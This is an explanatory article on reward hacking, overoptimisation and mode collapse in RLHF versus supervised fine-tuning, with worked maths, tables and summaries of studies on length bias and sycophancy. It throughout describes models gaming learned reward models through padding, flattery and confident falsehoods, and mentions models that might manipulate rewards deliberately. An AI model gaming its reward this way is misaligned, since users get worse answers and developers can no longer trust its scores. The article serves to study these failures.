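# Reward hacking and mode collapse in RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

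## What do supervised fine-tuning and RLHF each train a model to do?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turn a language model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. SFT trains the model to imitate example answers. RLHF trains it to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, a second network that developers have already trained on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Most chat assistants go through SFT first, then RLHF or a similar method.

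Two faults recur in models trained with RLHF. In reward hacking, the score rises through features that do not make the answers better. In mode collapse, the model gives mostly the same few kinds of answer when many would do. SFT is the natural method to compare with RLHF because it trains a model by imitation, without a score. The comparison depends on what each procedure optimises.

### Imitating examples

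A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 comes up 36% of the time. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

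A model can be treated as a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt, called a policy in reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF both shift probability from some answers to others, but they differ in what determines which answers become more likely.

The starting point is a base model, which has been pretrained on a large amount of text. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with more questions about capitals (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). After SFT, the model answers "The capital of France is Paris."

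SFT achieves this with a loss, a number that training pushes down. For a prompt x and an example answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

loss = − Σ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y)

where π is the probability the model assigns. This is the cross-entropy loss. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to it, a token at 0.5 adds 0.69, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so the largest corrections come where the example surprised the model most. Pretraining uses the same loss. What changes is the data, and also that developers usually leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, so that the model practises answering rather than asking.

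The SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the examples, and it does not rank one example above another. If 70% of the example answers to a type of question begin with "Yes" and 30% with "No", the ideal SFT model splits its answers 70 to 30 as well.

The standard example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT later followed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 passes over roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. The loss on held-out examples got worse after the first pass, but human ratings kept improving. The team chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score, so the SFT baseline they compared with RLHF is not quite pure imitation.

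### Turning comparisons into a score

The main practical argument for RLHF is that people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs to compare per prompt. To build the reward model, the team took an SFT model and replaced its final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and its answer.

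Fitting that number to comparisons requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for paired contests. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

For a score gap of 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance of being chosen. A gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises a loss equal to −log of the probability that the formula assigns to the labeller's choice. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the labeller chose the lower-scoring one.

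The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a reward of 5 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0. The score also reflects only how often people would choose an answer, not whether they would choose it for its accuracy or its confident tone.

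Reward models also don't fit human preferences very closely. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups and trained reward models on data from four. The models predicted those four groups' choices with 72% accuracy and the fifth group's with 70%. That is respectable given how much the labellers themselves disagreed, but a model's score can still differ a good deal from a person's considered opinion.

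### The RLHF objective and its ideal solution

With a reward model in hand, RLHF trains the policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the answers that the policy generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, π_ref, which is usually the SFT model from before this stage. KL divergence measures this distance as the average, over the policy's own answers, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and an answer that the policy gives twice as often as the reference model contributes 0.69 nats.

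The KL coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises moving away from the starting model. At β = 0.1, making an answer ten times as likely as it was under the starting model subtracts 0.23 points from that answer's reward, so the change is worthwhile only if the answer scores sufficiently better than the alternatives. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. At β = 0, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the objective does not refer to the starting model.

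According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto single high-scoring answers. Lambert reports that developers now drop the penalty in many training runs for reasoning models, where the reward comes from a check such as comparison with a known answer.

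The objective has an exact best solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's new probability is the probability the reference model gave it, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled by the constant Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one.

Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's answers, so they combine into the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Maximising this is equivalent to dividing by −β and minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Writing r/β as log exp(r/β) and normalising with Z turns this average into the KL divergence between π and the reweighted reference model, minus log Z, which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the reweighted reference model.

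A made-up case with three possible answers shows the size of the effect.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Ideal policy at β = 1 | Ideal policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 28% | 7% |
| B | 30% | 1 | 38% | 27% |
| C | 10% | 2 | 34% | 66% |

At β = 1 the top-scoring answer is not the most common one, because the reference model gave it so little probability. Halving β raises its probability to two thirds, which suggests that strong optimisation reduces variety. An answer with zero probability under the reference model would stay at zero whatever its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. Under this interpretation, the penalty is part of the target rather than an added safeguard.

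### What happens in practice

Nobody can compute the ideal policy directly because Z is a sum over every possible answer, so training has to approach it by trial and error. The classic algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

In each round, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each complete answer. The software then subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Another network, the value model, predicts the remaining reward at each point in the answer. The advantage is the actual result minus this prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also clips the update, so a token stops contributing for the rest of the round once its probability has moved by more than a set proportion, perhaps 20%, in the desired direction.

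The clip limits how far each update moves the policy from its previous version. Many small clipped updates can still add up to a large distance from the reference model, and the KL penalty penalizes that total distance.

The bigger difference is that SFT uses answers that exist before training begins, whereas in RLHF the policy generates its own training text as it goes. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for this stage had no human labels. The reward model scores the policy's answers in place of human labellers, including kinds of answer that no labeller saw.

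Developers accept the complexity of RLHF because it produces models that people prefer. In the InstructGPT tests, labellers liked plain GPT-3 least, then GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, then the SFT model, and they liked the models trained with PPO most.

Developers can use the same comparisons in simpler ways. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the policy without changing it, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. If developers then fine-tune the policy on the selected answers with the ordinary SFT loss, the method is called rejection sampling. This makes the distinction between imitation and reward optimisation less clear, because the policy learns to imitate answers chosen for their high reward.

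Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. It starts from the ideal solution above and solves it for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward Z cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone:

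loss = −log σ( β · log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the same function that gave 73% for a gap of 1. Training on this loss uses a fixed set of comparisons and doesn't require sampling from the policy.

DPO does not train a model to imitate the chosen answers, although it superficially resembles SFT. Lambert notes that in practice DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, the rejected one by more, and that researchers do not fully understand which outputs become more likely as a result. DPO still has a reward, which is based on the policy's probabilities relative to the reference model's.

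### Two different failures

Any reward model is a proxy for what developers want, and it can differ from what they want for two reasons. First, the answers people rate well are not always good answers. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) stress this gap in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, since raters comparing answers can prefer a confident falsehood. Second, the reward model only approximates people's ratings. In *Lecture 9* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because these happen to score well due to quirks in the reward model's training, although no human rater would favor such output.

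Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through features that do not make the answer better. Overoptimisation is the stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward, a better measure of quality that researchers use as a check, falls. A policy can hack the reward a little, for example by padding its answers, and still improve overall. Overoptimisation begins when the losses in quality outweigh the gains. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on, whereas an overoptimised policy scores higher even on new prompts, but the higher score no longer reflects better answers.

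Mode collapse means that a model's outputs concentrate on a few kinds of answer when many would do, whatever the quality of those answers. A model that always gives Paris as the capital of France has not collapsed, because no other answer is correct. In the extreme case, as *SuperHF* (2023) points out, maximising reward without the penalty leads a model to put all its probability on one optimal sequence.

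Mode collapse and reward hacking can occur separately. Suppose a thousand people each ask a model to name their new bakery. One model always answers "Crumb". This is a good name that would please any single customer, so the model isn't hacking its reward, but its output has collapsed to one answer. Raters who see one answer at a time won't detect this, however many of them a developer hires. Another model gives a thousand different names, most of them poor, and follows each with three paragraphs praising the customer's business sense, because its reward model gives high scores to length and praise. This model is hacking its reward in every reply, even though its names are varied.

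## Why can a rising reward score go with worse answers?

The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted people's choices between answers only about 70% of the time, so they must have scored some answers too high and others too low. Many of these errors cancel out when developers average the scores over a large batch of answers. RLHF, however, uses the scores to decide which answers become more likely. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and RLHF makes both kinds more likely.

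Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth and the highest estimate wins, so the winner usually pays too much. In best-of-N sampling, the more answers the reward model scores, the more likely it is that the top-scoring answer has a score that is much too high.

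### An example with three answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model can give only three answers to a prompt. Two of them come up 49% of the time each and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third comes up 2% of the time and has a true quality of 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a score for something irrelevant. If the irrelevant score is 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the other two, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer has the highest reward.

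This reward model would look good in testing because reward and quality have a correlation of 0.82 among the reference model's answers, and only about 4% of randomly drawn pairs include the rare answer. The formula for the ideal policy (reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled) shows what happens when training optimises against this reward model. The values of β are small because the rewards differ by only a fraction of a point.

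| KL coefficient β | Share of the rare answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly shifts probability from the mediocre answer to the good one, and the reward model ranks these two correctly. Once the mediocre answer has nearly disappeared, the reward can rise further only if the overrated answer replaces the good one. The average reward rises with each row of the table, while the average quality rises and then falls sharply.

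### When does a feature become more common?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an identity that covers any feature of an answer. Let g(y) be the feature. It might be 1 if the answer contains a bulleted list and 0 if it doesn't, or it might be the number of words. Write w(y) for exp(r(x, y)/β), the factor by which the ideal policy reweights each answer. The constant Z is the average of w over the reference model's answers, so the average of g under the ideal policy is E_ref[g·w]/Z. Subtracting the average of g under the reference model gives

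E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = (E_ref[g·w] − E_ref[g]·E_ref[w]) / Z = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

Because Z is always positive, a feature becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(reward/β) among the reference model's answers. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so they write exp(βr).) This holds whether or not the feature improves the answer, and whether or not the raters ever noticed it.

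Suppose 30% of the reference model's answers have a certain feature, and the feature earns one extra unit of reward, with everything else equal. The odds of an answer having it start at 0.3 to 0.7, and training multiplies them by exp(1/β). The share of answers with the feature rises to 54% at β = 1, 76% at β = 0.5, and 96% at β = 0.25. One unit of reward is a modest advantage, corresponding under the Bradley–Terry formula to raters choosing the answer with the feature 73% of the time. Training can therefore put a feature in nearly every answer even when raters choose the answer without it in about a quarter of comparisons.

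How much a feature spreads also depends on its starting share. For a yes-or-no feature with share p, Shapira and colleagues show that the change is proportional to p(1 − p), which is tiny when almost no answers have the feature. With the same one-unit advantage, a feature found in 0.1% of answers rises to only 0.3% at β = 1 and about 5% at β = 0.25. Gentle optimisation therefore mostly amplifies what the SFT model already does fairly often, such as writing at length, flattering the user or stating errors confidently.

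The identity uses exp(reward/β) rather than the reward itself, so whether a feature becomes more or less common can depend on β. Suppose half of the answers have a feature, and that 95% of those score 0 while 5% score 4, for an average of 0.2. All the answers without the feature score 0.5. At β = 4, the share of answers with the feature falls from 50% to 49%, as the averages would suggest. At β = 1, it rises to 69%, because exp(4) is about 55 and the few answers that score 4 make up most of the sum. A cautious trial run with a high β can therefore be misleading about the direction of the change in a stronger run with a lower β.

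The same mathematics explains the turning point in the three-answer table. As 1/β increases, the average of any feature changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward among the answers the policy gives at that β. The reward's covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so the average reward never falls. Average quality rises as long as better answers tend to score higher, and starts to fall when that correlation turns negative, which happens at a β of about 0.09 in the example. So a reward model can be reliable on the reference model's answers and still mislead on the answers the policy gives later.

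### Which errors lead to a fall?

Some reward errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which adding a constant to every true reward leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that random noise in the proxy reward need not make answers worse as the reward rises. If the proxy reward is true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are both normally distributed, expected quality rises linearly with the proxy reward. The slope is Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]. With equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward adds half a point of expected quality. More optimisation still helps in this case, though quality improves by less than the proxy reward does.

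For answers to get worse as the score rises, the reward model's errors must grow in the direction that optimisation pushes the policy. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers are better. The model learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers longer than any in the training data, where the rule no longer holds. The score may also omit part of what makes an answer good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score, in which case training does not favour the valid one.

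The shape of the curve therefore depends on where the errors are. Khalaf and colleagues list four patterns as optimisation gets stronger: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. They also state a theorem that, for best-of-N and similar methods, true quality has at most one turning point. This seems to also require that quality change direction at most once as the score rises. For example, with four answers of rising score and alternating quality (bad, good, bad, good), each far rarer than the one before, true quality would rise, fall and rise again as N increases. Where the condition holds, a developer with a trustworthy check on quality can increase N until measured quality starts to fall.

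### Measuring the rise and fall

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gave the first clear measurement of this effect in language models. Researchers trained a series of policies to summarise Reddit posts, each with a different KL coefficient, and asked labellers to compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation the labellers' ratings diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became negatively correlated with them. The same happened when the researchers optimised for ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a lower level with ROUGE than with the learned reward models.

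Human labels are too expensive for tracing such a curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, whose score served as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy. They could then look up the gold score of any answer at almost no cost.

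They described the results with two curves. R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it:

best-of-N: R = d(α_bon − β_bon · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α_RL − β_RL · log d)

α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is not the KL coefficient. The α term produces the initial rise and the β term produces the eventual fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000 and found that the curve still fitted, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. They warn that the reinforcement learning curve probably fails near zero, where its slope is infinite.

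For best-of-N, the KL divergence follows from N alone. Let u be the fraction of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer. That answer wins only if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, so best-of-N makes it N·u^(N−1) times as likely as before. The average logarithm of this factor, over the winning answers, is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The derivation assumes that no two samples tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats the formula as an upper bound. Ties can make the true value lower. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, best-of-N doesn't change its output, however large N is.

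With the made-up constants α_bon = 1 and β_bon = 0.25, the best-of-N curve is R = d − 0.25d².

| N | KL (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| about 147 | 4 | 1.00 (the peak) |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 0 |

With best-of-N, four samples give nearly two thirds of the largest possible gain, and it takes about 24 million to lose all of it. Best-of-N is a fairly safe way to use a flawed reward model because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Reinforcement learning doesn't limit KL divergence in this way. Each update starts from where the last one ended, and Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

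In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N both to improve the answers and to make them worse, so it did not do more damage per nat. KL can therefore be used to compare amounts of optimisation only within one method. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

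With larger reward models, gold scores were higher and declined less, and these trends were smooth across the whole range of sizes. More comparisons also helped once there were more than about 2,000. With fewer, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference, whereas collecting four times as many helped substantially.

The larger policy did not exploit the reward model more than the smaller one. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policies, both far less capable than current models, and they caution that models able to manipulate the reward deliberately could break the trend.

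"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but brought no measurable improvement in gold reward. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. This doesn't fit well with the usual account of RLHF, in which the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. All the paper's other reinforcement learning experiments left the penalty out, and the paper notes that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

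Later work fits this reading fairly well. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that tuning the KL coefficient improved the gold score that PPO reached, as choosing a good stopping point would, but that correcting the reward model for the policy's changing answers improved it more. Gao and colleagues' curve also fits this reading. If developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one, the formula predicts an extra gain of β_RL · d · log k. This assumes that the constants stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

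Gold scores also rise and then fall with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes models trained on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. In a medical run, the gold score on questions from outside the training distribution rose with the proxy, peaking at 31% around step 240. It then fell while the proxy climbed to 72%, and the model was worse at step 600 than at step 240. In a science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

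### How much does more preference data help?

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that developers allow, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

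√min(log M, K)

The argument assumes that the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that moves at most K nats from the reference model then cannot gain more than σ√(2K), even with perfect information about the answers. The data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of those has an expected advantage of at most about σ√(2 log 2M). The policy's gain is capped by the smaller of the two limits. If K is well below log M, the developer has collected more comparisons than the policy can use, and if K is well above log M, the policy is moving further than the data can guide it.

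Adding data helps little, since going from 10,000 comparisons to a million multiplies √log M by only 1.22. The law also implies that ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats of optimisation.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, while √M explained 80% and M explained 57%, so the sharply diminishing returns look real. The exact form is less certain, because plain log M explained 99.0% for the same proxy and fit very slightly better than √log M with noisy labels. For the larger proxies with clean labels, √log M fit better than log M, and the difference was statistically significant.

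The theory leaves out generalisation. It assumes that the quality of every answer is independent, so comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to answers that no one has compared, and overoptimisation happens when they generalise badly. The formula gives an upper limit on the gain but doesn't describe the decline that can follow. The experiments reweighted or selected from a fixed pool of 8,192 answers per prompt, without training a policy. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

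### The same curve without a separate reward model

DPO doesn't use a reward model to score new answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the problem still occurs with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same kind of data. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven settings of the KL coefficient, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries against those in the dataset.

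With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. With a weak constraint, most runs peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N curve, fitted about equally well, so these data confirm the rise and fall but don't show which formula is right.

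DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so the explanation is somewhat different. Its loss depends only on the chosen and rejected answers in each pair, which are a tiny fraction of the answers a model could give. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model finds A and B equally likely. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has looked at C. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives A and B the same probability, so it is the same whether they get 50% each or 1% each, though the second case leaves 98% for C.

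Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem and saw probability move to sequences that were not in the training data. When DPO makes both answers in a pair less likely, the lost probability may go to such sequences. In the summarisation runs, the usual training statistics, loss and the accuracy with which the policy's implicit reward ranked the pairs, had little relation to the win rate, so a developer has to judge the model's actual answers to find when the win rate peaks.

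### What can a synthetic gold reward show about human judgement?

Most of these curves come from experiments in which a model provides the labels instead of people. This setup is good for studying the gap between a reward model and whatever produced its labels, because the labels are cheap, the target is known exactly, and researchers can repeat the experiment with a hundred times as much data.

A gold model cannot show the gap between its training labels and good answers. If raters favour confident falsehoods, a gold model trained on their choices will too, and its score will rise as the policy learns to bluff. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. One prompt in their paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy model ranked the correct answer, "A sponge", as the best of 10, and the gold model scored it 0.48. The proxy's top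 choice from 100 answers was about a tornado, and the gold score of −0.34 exposed the proxy's error. Its top choice from 30,000 was about a pothole, but the gold model scored that answer 0.55, higher than the correct one.

The proxy and the gold model may also share mistakes. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, both had the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxy learned from the gold model's labels. When a policy exploits an error that both models make, the gold score doesn't drop, so such an experiment can make overoptimisation look milder, or appear to start later, than it would with human judges.

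Unlike a single gold model, people also disagree with each other and with themselves. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compares three sources of preferences: crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated annotators with 25% of the training labels flipped at random. The GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human annotators about as often as they agreed with one another (65% against 66%). But the win rate rose and then fell only with labels from the crowdworkers and the noisy pool. With the GPT-4 labels, it kept rising throughout the range tested.

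*AlpacaFarm* suggests that inconsistent labels may make the reward model worse and so easier to exploit. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues found a fall in answer quality even with noise-free labels. But it does affect which method looks better. With the GPT-4 labels, best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. With human preferences for both training and testing, PPO won 55% of its comparisons against a fixed baseline model and best-of-1,024 won 51%.

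## Why do answers get longer?

Length is the best-documented feature that RLHF amplifies, partly because researchers can measure it by counting tokens, without a gold reward model or human judges. After SFT, a model's answers are about as long as the examples it learned to imitate, and RLHF then usually makes them longer.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, an SFT model replied with one sentence about muscle memory. After RLHF, the model wrote a paragraph that added discomfort, the risk of injury, personal preference and medical conditions, then concluded that it was mostly a matter of "choice and comfort". The second answer lists more factors, but it is hardly a better explanation.

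### Comparing answers of the same length

Singhal and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters on three preference datasets, all meant to capture helpfulness. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question is the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange. The RLCD preferences are synthetic. A model wrote both answers, and a prompt steered one of them towards being unhelpful.

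PPO raised both reward and answer length on all three. To separate the two, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token length bands and compared the rewards of SFT and PPO answers within each band. The average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each band, estimates how much reward the model gained without writing longer answers.

| Dataset | Mean length after SFT | Mean length after PPO | Reward gain | Share of gain independent of length |
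|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 0.82 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 0.89 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 0.94 | 27% |

The exact shares are uncertain. On WebGPT, the SFT and PPO answers hardly overlapped in length, so the 2% is based on few comparable answers. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL coefficient of 0.12 instead of 0.04, which kept the lengths closer together. The share independent of length was still small, at 15% on WebGPT and 19% on RLCD. The Stack figure may be too high, because the SFT answers there were already close to the length limit and the policy could gain little reward by writing more.

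### Rewarding length alone

If PPO mostly learns to write more, a reward that ignores content should do about as well as a learned one. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens scores 1 and an answer half as long scores 0.5, whatever either of them says. As a further comparison, they drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. A panel of simulated annotators from *AlpacaFarm* then compared each model's answers with ordinary SFT answers.

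| Method | WebGPT: wins over SFT (length) | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

On this measure, reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons did about as well as a token counter, which scored 56% without any information about what people want. This casts doubt on both the reward models and the measure. A developer who saw only the reward model's 58% would have concluded that it had learned what people want from an answer.

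A preference for long answers among the judges doesn't explain all the results in the table. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the model trained on the length reward won with an average of 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues hypothesize that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetition and other padding would take the policy far from the SFT model, so the easiest way to reach the target length may be to add description in ordinary prose. If they are right, the length reward accidentally improved the answers somewhat.

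### How a slight tilt in the data becomes a strong bias

The preference data favoured long answers only mildly. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the labels 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. But among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores had an average correlation with length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. By the covariance identity, a positive correlation between score and length is enough to make answers longer.

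Singhal and colleagues tracked how a reward model scored each pair of training answers over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero, which means that the model never learned to tell the answers apart. Most of its confident predictions, and nearly all of its confident mistakes, favored the longer answer. These models seem to rely on length because it is easy to learn, while most of the other reasons people preferred an answer were too hard for them to learn.

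Other training goals can favor shorter answers. For harmlessness, a short refusal is often the best reply. The scores of a reward model that the same team trained for harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, and PPO against it did not lengthen answers.

### What the countermeasures cost

The team then tried to stop the growth in length at several points. The percentages in the next table are win rates against standard PPO, so 50% means equally good. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

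| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | 230 tokens, 50% | 257 tokens, 50% | 94 tokens, 50% |
| Higher KL coefficient | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Penalty on length | failed | failed | 72 tokens, 44% |
| Omitting long answers from updates | 127 tokens, 48% | failed | failed |
| Reward model trained on balanced data | no result | 148 tokens, 57% | 82 tokens, 44% |
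| SFT only | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |

The changes to PPO itself (the first three after standard PPO) all reduced the reward, and none brought the length back to the SFT level. The trade-off could still be reasonable. On WebGPT, omitting long answers removed most of the extra length, and the two-point loss was not statistically significant. But the frequent failures suggest that the policy had trouble finding any way to raise its reward other than writing longer answers.

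Balancing the data acts earlier, before the reward model is trained. The researchers discarded pairs until preferred answers were longer by a given amount as often as they were shorter by that amount. On Stack, this gave the best result in the table. The answers were shorter than the SFT model's, and the judges preferred them to standard PPO's. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, its scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length, even though the apparent cause of the bias had been removed.

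### ODIN: a reward model with two outputs

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, accept that a reward model will learn about length and give that knowledge somewhere to go. Their reward model has two final layers on top of one shared network. One produces a quality score and the other a length score, and training combines three aims:

- The sum of the two scores should predict people's choices, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.
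- The length score should correlate with the number of tokens as strongly as possible, and the quality score as little as possible.
- The weights of the two layers should be orthogonal, so that they draw on different directions in the network's internal representation.

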